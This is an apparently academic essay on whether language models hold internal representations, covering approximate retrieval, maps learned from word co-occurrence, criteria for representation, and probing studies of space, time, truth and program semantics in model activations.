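A lookup table can also cover more inputs if it doesn't require exact matches. Yetman discusses two proposals of this kind from 2024. Walid Saba describes language models as fuzzy hash tables, and Subbarao Kambhampati describes what they do as approximate retrieval. A fuzzy hash table sorts similar inputs into the same bucket and gives them similar outputs.

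Yetman's example is a program that translates English words into French by comparing pairs of adjacent letters. It has learned one bucket for "cat", which leads to *chat*, and another for "kitten", which leads to *chaton*. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" fit the "kitten" bucket best, so it outputs *chaton*, whereas an exact lookup table would have returned nothing.

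Yetman replies that this is not an alternative to representation, because the buckets are plausibly learned representations of features of the input. The program compares a new word with what it has stored about spelling and acts on the result. The same would hold for a system that judged grammar by comparing sentences with stored patterns.

The reply counts against the view that approximate retrieval needs no informative internal states, but it establishes less than the representation account needs. The translation program would also give *chaton* for "kite", because its buckets track letter pairs rather than anything about young cats. Similarly, a language model might group Ruth's story with other stories about hidden objects because they share vocabulary. It would then represent the story's wording but still have no state that stands for where the ring is.

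A habit theorist could propose finer buckets, including a single one for all stories in which a ring ends up in a teapot, regardless of who put it there or how the story is worded. But a network that sorted stories this way would have a state that carries information about the ring's location and shapes its answer, so calling the process retrieval would no longer distinguish it from representation. The useful question is which properties the network sorts stories by, and answering it takes experiments on the network.

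### Maps from counts

Yetman also considers Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, a compressed copy of the web that has lost the exact words. He answers that compression is one way a system could come to form representations. For example, a table of how often each pair of 50 cities is mentioned together has 1,225 entries, while a flat map of them needs only 100 coordinates. If cities near each other are mentioned together more often, a map is a compact way to store roughly what the table contains.

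In a small example that can be worked out exactly, four towns, A, B, C and D, stand at equal intervals along a road. A body of text mentions each pair of neighbouring towns together 8 times, each pair two apart 4 times, and the pair three apart twice. We can define the distance between two towns as $4 - \log_2 n$, where $n$ is the number of times the text mentions them together.

| Pairs of towns | Times mentioned together | Distance |
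|---|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–D | 8 | 1 |
| A–C, B–D | 4 | 2 |
| A–D | 2 | 3 |

The distances place the towns at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a straight line, which matches their layout along the road. We can recover this order without any sentence stating that B lies between A and C. We can't tell from the counts which end is east, because the mirror image fits equally well, and we get the spacing in steps, not miles. The formula works perfectly only because the counts in this example were chosen to halve with each step.

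The principle also holds for newspaper text, although it is messier. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) searched samples of three to five million words from each of three American newspapers for the names of 50 large US cities. Direct mentions of two cities together were too rare to count reliably, so they used latent semantic analysis, which gives words similar vectors if they occur in similar paragraphs. They measured the similarity of every pair of cities and had software arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones were close together. The resulting maps correlated with the real one at 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

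News stories often open with a city and its state, which might have produced the effect. Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the analysis on a trillion-word web corpus, counting how often two city names appeared within five words of each other, and obtained 0.32. They also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a blank sheet. The students' average map scored 0.56 on the same overall measure, barely above the *Wall Street Journal*. This measure somewhat understates the students' advantage, since they scored about 0.8 on both longitude and latitude, while the *Journal* scored 0.61 on longitude and 0.32 on latitude.

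These maps are rough and share the weakness of the four towns. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, note that the method couldn't distinguish the real layout from one with north and south reversed. Still, the software recovered a good part of the layout from data on which words occur together, with no experience of places and no instructions about geography.

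Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, turned this from an observation into a theory. They began with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, learned only from how often pairs of words occur together. They assumed that for words on some scale, such as months or years, the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together depends on how common each is and on the distance between them:

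$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j))$$

The four towns follow this rule. Halving at each step is an example of the exponential decline that Karkada and colleagues found in real text about months and years.

A circle follows for the months. Embedding training makes the dot product of two vectors reflect how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. If that quantity depends only on the gap between two months, then moving every month forward by one leaves all the dot products unchanged. The vectors must therefore form a closed, regular loop. In suitable coordinates, a month at angle $\theta$ on a yearly clock face has the vector

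$$(a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos 2\theta,\; a_2\sin 2\theta,\; \ldots)$$

up to a constant. The sizes $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ shrink along the list, so the first two coordinates dominate, and they trace a circle. The same reasoning gives an open curve for historical years. For the US states, which are unevenly spaced, Karkada and colleagues had to compute the pattern numerically. The predicted shapes closely matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models.

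They then deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words carry information about the season, since "ski" often appears with December and "beach" with August, and the months could be placed by those words alone. Number words, which are not tied to a season, did not restore the order. By contrast, *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional co-occurrence models needed city names to appear together. Perhaps its texts had fewer other words that indicate a location.

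The theory covers fixed vectors, but a transformer also adjusts its vectors to the context. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months' vectors became more circular from layer to layer, which their theory doesn't explain. The theory also didn't cover how models arrange categories within categories, such as kinds of animal. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces that arrangement to co-occurrence too.

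*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much of a large model's geography could come from fixed associations, using a dataset of nearly 40,000 places. Fixed word vectors predicted the places' coordinates with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Probes that Gurnee and Tegmark had trained on Llama-2's activations reached 0.88 to 0.91. Part of the difference came from ambiguous names. When Barenholtz used fixed vectors for Wikipedia entries, each tied to one place, they matched a transformer with 2.8 billion parameters. He treats these scores as a minimum for what association can support, because one vector per word is a poor model of how words relate.

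Language models may learn more than statistics about pairs of words. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), transformers that learned isolated facts about which items are linked arranged all the items in an overall geometry, although storing the links would have been enough. The cause was unclear. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) found that whether such a geometry emerges depends on the relations to be learned, and that plain associative storage can be enough for symmetric ones.

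The map results help the habit theorist in one respect, because a map inside a language model is no evidence that the model learned by anything more than association. But the habit theorist also claims that no internal stand-in is needed, and the same results count against that claim. If association has arranged a network's vectors so that Memphis lies near Nashville, and the network uses that arrangement to determine which of two cities is closer, then association has produced a stand-in rather than replaced one. Similarly, a student who learned geography only from newspapers would still have a map in her head. In Louwerse and Zwaan's study, only the researchers used the map. Counting words can't establish whether a language model uses the map it has.

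### Proofs that nobody had written

The training text is full of cities and months, so a sceptic can always suspect that the model is repeating something it has already seen. That can't explain the several results AI systems proved in 2026 that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. Some of the proofs were written so that a program called a proof checker could verify every step.

No model can have retrieved such a proof whole, because no text contained it. Block dismissed his machine because a programmer had thought of every good reply beforehand, and that reason doesn't apply to a proof nobody had found. A model may well have retrieved many of the parts, since long proofs use known results and standard moves.

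The Lean checker can't explain the model's success by itself. A program that proposed steps at random and kept whatever Lean accepted would in principle reach any proof eventually. But there are $10^{94}$ possible strings of just 20 tokens, which is too many to search at random, just as it is too many to store in a look-up table. Something in the model must have steered it towards promising steps.

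We can't tell from the proofs what that something is. Nguyen, who thinks that current models go well beyond n-gram rules, speculated that they might apply similar rules to categories of words. A very rich version of this, operating on types of argument, would still be a form of learned association. Models might also approximately retrieve methods that worked on similar problems, or they might have internal states that track the mathematical objects in the argument, much as a state might track Ruth's ring. A proof checker can't help to choose among these mechanisms, because it checks only a proof's form and would accept the same valid proof whichever mechanism had produced it.

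## What would make an internal state a representation?

Researchers can record every number a network computes between reading Ruth's story and naming the teapot. In machine learning, "representation" is often just another word for these numbers, also called activations, and in that sense every language model has representations by definition.

Ramsey (2015), in *Must cognition be representational?*, objected to this loose usage in psychology, where many theorists define cognition as the processing of representations. That definition gives them a reason to find representations in any model they want to count as cognitive. As a result, he argues, the word now covers almost anything that an input triggers and that helps produce the output. He says the representational theory of mind is becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind", which he calls utterly vacuous. His main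 examples are neural networks. Their nodes and connections pass activation along and are critical to the result, but in many of these models he sees no legitimate reason to say that they represent anything. Similarly, the pipe between a boiler and a radiator helps heat the room, but calling it a representation of warmth explains nothing.

Ramsey thinks people who believe in representations have the most to gain from a stricter concept, because a representational explanation is only interesting if it could have turned out false. He does not deny in this paper that representations exist.

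### Two sets of conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria that researchers can test on a language model. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, if it meets all of them:

1. *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
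2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory, since philosophers will fill in the details differently. Yetman goes further and gives four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient, though he takes no position on whether each is necessary. A system's internal state represents some feature if:

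1. *Information*: the state carries information about the feature.
2. *Exploitability*: the system is able to exploit that information.
3. *Behaviour*: exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly where the feature is concerned.
4. *Role*: the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

"Robustly" means that small changes in the circumstances don't upset the behaviour, including changes the system never actually meets.

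Yetman illustrates the conditions with a street map of Toronto. If its owner could use it only to soak up spilled milk, the map would still carry information about the streets, but he couldn't exploit that information. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but ink is irrelevant to how the owner finds his way, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. The conditions therefore exclude most of what a state happens to be correlated with, which is the kind of distinction Ramsey found missing.

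### How much information a state carries

Harding and Yetman both use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$, in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known.

Take a set of stories in which the ring is in a teapot half the time and in a biscuit tin the other half. Before anyone looks inside the network, the uncertainty about the ring's location is exactly one bit. Now imagine that some state in the network has two possible values, and that it matches the location 90% of the time, whichever location it is. The remaining uncertainty is

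$$H(X \mid Y) = -(0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47$$

so the state carries about $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. A perfect match would carry one bit and a coin toss none. A state that matched 51% of the time would carry roughly 0.0003 bits. That would satisfy Yetman's information condition, which asks only for more than zero, although he expects real systems to rely on much better proxies. Harding asks for a sufficiently high amount, which she estimates by training a classifier on the activations.

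Oddly, a state that matched the ring's location only 10% of the time would carry the same 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew this could reverse its reading. Mutual information is also symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several fields use the word "representation", Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight.

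Language models' internal states carry so much information that finding some of it is weak evidence that a state is a representation. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost never leave a standard transformer in exactly the same state at the last token position. The proof covers randomly initialized networks and shows that ordinary training preserves the property. They also compared the last-position states of 100,000 prompts in each of several models, about five billion pairs per model, and found no two identical. Their program recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small.

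The final state after Ruth's story therefore determines the whole story, including where the ring is. But this is just as true of an untrained network, which would answer the question about the jeweller with gibberish. As Baker and colleagues note, processing can preserve information about an input or lose it, but can't add any. If carrying information were enough for representation, the best representation of the ring's location would be the prompt, and processing it would be pointless.

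Processing can improve the format of the information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction about prompts. Each set of activations comes from exactly one text, so recovery has a single right answer, and the difficulty is in computing it efficiently. Baker and colleagues give the example of the eye. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain must process them much further before that information is easy to use.

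Information can also be in a convenient format without being used. When people judge the overall direction of a field of moving dots, their nervous systems may carry information about the directions of many individual dots, and only some of it may affect the judgement. An *inert representation* is information that a probe can read from a model but that plays no causal part in the task. Despite the name, it fails Harding's use criterion and Yetman's role condition.

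Block's table of whole conversations is a harder case. The machine's current place in the table depends on the story, so it carries information about where the ring is. That place also has a causal role, because an engineer who moved the machine to the matching entry for a biscuit tin would make it print "tin". The machine's behaviour is also very robust. But the entries share no record of the ring's location, and if they are in arbitrary order, someone who had studied a million of them still couldn't read the location from the next one. Harding requires a readout to work on inputs that weren't used to fit it, so the table fails her information criterion. It is less clear that Yetman's conditions exclude the table. He objects that look-up tables can't deal with unfamiliar inputs, but Block's imaginary table already contains every input it could receive.

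Restrictions on the readout also matter when testing whether a network uses a state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Any claim that a state is the network's record of the ring therefore depends partly on an assumption about how simply networks store such things.

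### One task or many

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. A researcher chooses a set of inputs and a standard for good answers, then tests whether the network uses the information for that task. Fixing the task in advance lets Harding set aside the question of whether a model's states are about the world.

Yetman thinks this gives up too much. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and it explains his other trips across the city equally well. Saying that he has a map for only this one trip would explain much less.

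One of the network's states might affect its answer to "Where is the ring?" but not its answer when the user asks which object in the kitchen nobody should fill with boiling water. By Harding's criteria, the state may then represent the ring's location for the purpose of answering the first question but not the second. Yetman would want the state to contribute more generally to behaviour concerning the ring's location.

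Harding's version is closer to what a single experiment can establish, since every experiment uses a particular task. But Yetman's is more useful against the habit account. If a state helps answer only one kind of question, a habit theorist could describe it as an intermediate step in a learned link between a kind of story and a kind of answer. That description is much harder to defend if the state helps answer many kinds of question, including ones that rarely follow such stories.

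### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with BERT, an early language model from Google. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a state in the network can misrepresent a word's part of speech. To test the explanation, the researcher would change the relevant state so that it marks "waltzes" as a noun, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether BERT's classification improves.

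Allowing for error also helps to settle what a state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a state that normally responds to dogs but also responds to a horse in poor light. Either the state represents dogs and this response is an error, or it represents anything that is a dog or a badly lit horse and the response is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Correlations alone can't solve it, because the state correlates with both dogs and badly lit horses. Many theories instead appeal to function, meaning what the system is set up to do with the state.

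The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that if representing were simply carrying information in this sense, nothing could misrepresent. Mutual information avoids this problem because it describes a pattern over many cases. A state that matches the ring's location in only 90% of stories still has 0.53 bits of mutual information with that location.

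Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions for representation. A map that shows only the highways correctly is mostly wrong, but it serves a driver who keeps to the highways. A perfect map will reliably mislead someone who lines up its compass wrongly. So a map's accuracy doesn't by itself explain whether its user succeeds or fails. Yetman also points out that knowledge is a kind of representation and cannot be false.

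These cases do little to undermine Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The highway map contains many errors, and Harding herself says that misrepresentation usually, though not always, harms performance. As for knowledge, the belief that the ring is in the teapot could have been false if Ruth had moved the ring, although nobody would then have called it knowledge. Yetman's better point is that a state's accuracy explains nothing until we also know how the rest of the system uses it.

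Others have proposed both weaker and stricter requirements. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for deciding when a model has beliefs. Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend a stricter standard for representations that work like maps. Such a state must share some of the structure of the thing it represents, guide action by means of that shared structure, and be usable when the thing is absent. The system must also be able to detect a mismatch between the two. A text-only model can't check its record against the ring itself, though it might check it against the story. Lee and Calder allow that there may be other ways to represent, so failing their test wouldn't show that a model has no representations.

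### Three ways to reach the school

Yetman gives an example of why behaviour can't settle whether these conditions hold. Maha is driving home from work along a route she has memorised when her partner rings and asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is. Later she arrives home with the children.

She may have used a map, on her phone or in her head. But she may also have tried every road until one led to the school, or she may tend to turn right when she is lost, and right turns happen to lead there in that part of town. Neither the search nor the habit requires any state in her that carries information about where the school is. If she had come home without the children, that wouldn't prove she had no map, because roadworks could have blocked every route or the map could have been slightly wrong.

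The right turns are a *heuristic*, a rule that works in some conditions without solving the general problem. Language models have heuristics too. Yetman discusses a case from 2019 in which BERT was tested on whether one sentence follows from another. It tended to answer yes whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. Under a rule like this, "The lawyer paid the doctor" would follow from "The doctor paid the lawyer".

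Using a heuristic can be an alternative to representing one feature but still involve representing another. BERT presumably had a state that carried information about shared words and drove its answers. If so, it may well have represented word overlap. The overlap rule is an alternative only to the claim that BERT represented whether one sentence follows from another. Maha's right turns are a purer case of habit, since she can make them without tracking anything about the school. A network that names the container mentioned nearest to the ring is more like BERT, since it may represent word order but not the ring's location.

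Heuristics also show that robustness comes in degrees. Right turns may take Maha to the school from many starting points, but not if a road is closed or she is in another city. The overlap rule works on common test sets but fails on one designed to defeat it. Yetman doesn't think anyone can draw a universal line between robust and fragile behaviour, because the range that matters depends on what we want to explain. For example, if we want to know why Saul is so good at making friends, it is irrelevant that he can't befriend jellyfish.

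A researcher could make the stories about Ruth's ring harder step by step. The nearest-container rule already fails when there are two rings in two containers. It also fails if the story says, without naming the ring, that Ruth swapped the contents of the teapot and the tin. But it would be unreasonable to require perfection, since most human readers would lose track after a dozen swaps, and that wouldn't show that people never represent where things are.

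### What each account predicts

Someone who knows how to multiply can work out 13 × 12, but a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for it. If language models were plain look-up tables, they would likewise fail on any unfamiliar input. The hypothesis that they rely on more flexible habits, such as frames with gaps to fill, makes weaker predictions, because such habits can also succeed with new material that resembles the old.

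The table below compares this flexible habit account with a representation account. On the habit account, the model works from links between words and can copy words from the prompt. On the representation account, it keeps a record of where the ring is and uses that record for several purposes. A habit theorist could match the representation account on any single row by adding more links. The two accounts remain distinct as long as those links don't all run through one state that carries the ring's location.

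| Test | Habit account | Representation account | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decoding** the ring's location with a readout of any complexity | Succeeds, because the activations preserve the text | Succeeds | Yes |
| **Decoding** it with a simple readout, in stories worded unlike those used to fit it | Gets worse as the wording differs more | Succeeds | Only for similar wording |
| **Intervention** on the activations at the word "teapot", making them resemble those for "tin" | The model copies "tin" | The model answers "tin" | Yes |
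| **Intervention** on a later record of the location, leaving the activations at "teapot" alone | The model still answers "teapot" | The model answers "tin", unless it has a second record | No |
| **Unfamiliar combinations** that put new names and objects into a familiar kind of story | Succeeds by filling the gaps in a frame | Succeeds | Yes |
| **Unfamiliar combinations** with several rings, several containers and swapped contents | Fails more often as the story moves away from familiar patterns | Succeeds until the story overloads the record | Only for easy cases |
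| **Transfer** to a new kind of question about the ring | Succeeds if training linked similar stories and questions | Succeeds if the network can use the record for that question | Often |
| **Transfer** after an intervention on the record, with several kinds of question | Changes the answers to one kind of question at most | Changes the answers to all of them in the same direction | No |

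## What does it show when a probe can read a fact from a model's activations?

If a network answers from a record of where Ruth's ring is, researchers ought to be able to find that record in its activations. Their usual tool is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained on activations. With probes, they have recovered the latitudes of cities, the release years of songs and the truth of sentences from language models. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form simple enough for that probe to read, but not that the model uses it.

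### A map from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama-2 models. Their largest set of names contained 39,585 places with known coordinates, and they worked in five steps:

1. Run each name, such as "Caspian Sea", through the model and record the residual stream at the name's last token, at one layer. In the 70-billion-parameter model this gives 8,192 numbers for each place.
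2. Pair each list of numbers with the place's latitude and longitude.
3. Set some of the places aside for testing.
4. With the rest, find a weight for each of the 8,192 numbers so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the latitude. Find another set of weights for the longitude.
5. Compute the weighted sums for the places set aside, and compare them with the true coordinates.

A probe of this kind is *linear*, because its prediction is just a weighted sum. If $A$ holds the activations, with one row per place, and $Y$ holds the coordinates, the fitted weights are

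$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W}\; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit patterns that occur only by chance in the training places. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

Gurnee and Tegmark did the same for places in the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines. The table gives their results for the largest model. An R² of 1 is perfect. For each item, the *proximity error* is the share of items whose predictions are closer to that item's true value than its own prediction is, so random guessing scores 0.5.

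| Names | Number | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error with a whole block left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (a country) |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (a state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (a borough) |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (a century) |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (a decade) |
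| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (a year) |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models generally did better. More flexible probes, with a layer of 256 artificial neurons, scored almost no better.

The last column addresses Gurnee and Tegmark's worry that the model may record only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn from its labels that anything marked as French belongs at about 46° north and 2° east, and it would put every French town in the middle of France. It would score well, but the geography would have come from the labels rather than the model.

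If the model only marked each place with its country, a probe trained without French places could not learn where to put the French mark. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the training data, one at a time. The error on the missing country more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put the country in the right direction from the average of the other places, but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence for a map, since the model might also have marks for larger regions that cross borders. Leaving out a century hardly affected the predicted dates, but that test is easier because a probe can interpolate between the centuries on either side of most missing ones.

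Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, returned to the US places and the release dates with a probe that doesn't assume the model uses latitude, longitude or calendar years. The probe searches for the functions of place or time that a weighted sum of activations can predict best. In Llama-2-7B, some of these functions pick out individual states and others pick out single decades. The best-predicted function of place was easier to predict than latitude or longitude. The worry about country marks was therefore partly right, because the model does carry something like state membership alongside information about position.

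There is also some evidence that the model uses the dates a probe can read. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the output of a single neuron in Llama-2-7B, which changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Modell added vectors for particular years to the activations at the end of a work's title, and the model became more likely to give that year or one close to it as the release date. This worked up to about layer 15 of 32. From layer 20 onwards it had no effect, although the probe could read dates from those layers about as well as from earlier ones. Presumably the model had already passed the date on to later words by then, so the date still readable at the title no longer affected the answer.

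None of this tells us how the model acquired its map, since word co-occurrence alone can produce a rough one.

### When the probe does the work

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the task from the labels instead of reading the answer from the model. Suppose a probe reads the activations at a city's name and classifies the city as north or south of the equator. The data cover 500 cities, each appearing in many different sentences, and the probe gets 96% of new sentences right.

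Now toss a coin for each city, label it "north" or "south" accordingly, and keep that label wherever the city appears. The language model can't have learned how the coins fell. If a new probe scores well above 50% on these labels, it must have memorised which city has which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, call this kind of exercise a *control task*. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Two probes for the invented example might score as follows:

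| Probe | Real hemispheres | Coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large neural network | 96% | 91% | 5 points |
| Linear | 95% | 60% | 35 points |

The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is weak evidence about the model, because the probe could have memorised the hemispheres just as it memorised the coin tosses. The linear probe had much less capacity to memorise them.

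Hewitt and Liang found almost this pattern in ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, and the control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Barez and colleagues point out that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe has read the property or exploited something else.

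The control has its own weakness. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that in a control task "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whereas in English it can be either. A probe does best on such a task by memorising each word's label, so the control measures how well a probe memorises and reveals little about how well it can work out an answer from context. Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on names that were not in the training set, so memorised names can't explain their scores, but it is harder to rule out that the probes worked out the answers themselves.

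### Truth, or something that goes with it

A probe can also detect something that is in the model but isn't what the researchers were looking for. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using LLaMA-30B's activations. They trained the probes on subjects such as animals, cities and companies, then tested them on scientific facts. Accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer, which suggested that the probes had found something general about truth.

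Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. They trained new probes on all the original statements, including the scientific facts, and on 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that only correlated with truth in the training sentences. That feature could be whether the words in a sentence usually belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "doesn't". On a habit account, we would expect the model to have a state that tracks this.

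Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replied that such failures came more from the models than from the probes. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the far more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though success meant only that a probe ranked a true statement above a false one more than half the time, which is a weak standard. Bao and colleagues also replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, and their truth probes fell from perfect scores to roughly chance. An untrained network's activations still contain the information in the text, so these probes were evidently too simple to work out the truth from the text alone.

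The layer a probe is trained on also affects what it detects. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 were wrong almost every time, calling true statements false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 and tested only plain sentences would have wrongly concluded that the probe there detected truth in general.

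This doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last few layers of an older model. Together, the studies suggest that newer and larger models compute something closer to truth, at least for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues found that what the models compute becomes much less reliable when they have to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", or do arithmetic in several steps.

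A probe for Ruth's ring could go wrong in the same way. If every training story that mentions a teapot also puts the ring in it, the probe may learn only to detect mentions of a teapot. The test set would need stories in which Ruth considers the teapot and then chooses the biscuit tin.

### Reading a robot's position

A probe's failure to read a fact is no easier to interpret than its success. The probe may be reading activations at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, dated headlines more accurately when they added a full stop and read the activations there instead of at the last word. The probe may also be too simple to extract the information in the form the network stores it.

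Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran into the second problem. They trained a transformer on 500,000 short programs for a robot that moves around an 8-by-8 grid, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. Before each program, the training text included five pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after the program ran, but never where the robot was partway through. By the end of training, when given five new pairs, the model wrote a program that worked for all five 92.4% of the time.

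While the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard probed its activations for three facts about the robot's state after the commands written so far: its position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe had a combined accuracy of 63.2%, while a probe with two hidden layers reached 82.3% on the same activations, so using only the linear probe would have badly underestimated how much information they held.

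But a stronger probe again raises the suspicion that the probe computes the answer itself. The model might store only the starting grids and a list of the commands it has written, and the probe might learn to carry out the commands. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Random labels can't test it, because they destroy the connection between the commands and the robot's position, so every probe would fail, including one that carries out commands.

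They solved this by keeping the activations and the written commands but changing what the commands mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In a more drastic version, "turn right" makes the robot move forward, "move" makes it turn left and "turn left" makes it turn right. They ran the same programs under the new meanings to get new positions, then trained new probes to predict those positions from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should have learned the new meanings about as easily as the original ones.

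| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | Drastic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, so the activations fit the training programs' original meanings better than the altered ones. Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis on this basis. The left-right swap is arguably the fairer comparison, because a mirrored path should be no harder to work out, but the drop there is small for the stronger probes. The 76.1% in the bottom row also shows how much a probe with two hidden layers can compute for itself. The results support the claim that the model tracks some of the robot's situation, but far less of it than the headline figure of 82.3% suggests.

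The robot's future situation is absent in a further sense, because the model has not yet written the part of the program that leads to it. The strongest probe could predict that situation two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, slightly better than the 75.6% from assuming nothing will change.

### A grid that models learn and mostly don't use

Even if a probe passes all these tests, we can't tell from its accuracy whether the model uses the direction the probe relies on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the same activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether models use what probes rely on, by removing features from activations. Removing features that both the probe and the model's behaviour relied on changed the model's output much more often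 than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that models can build a representation of a structure and then mostly fail to use it. In one example, the structure is a 4-by-4 grid of 16 common, unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", placed at random. To produce a list, researchers start at one word, repeatedly step to a random neighbouring word, and write down each word they land on. The list looks like nonsense, but every word is a neighbour of the word before. Park and colleagues had shown at ICLR 2025 that as a model reads more of such a list, its activations for the words come to mirror the hidden grid.

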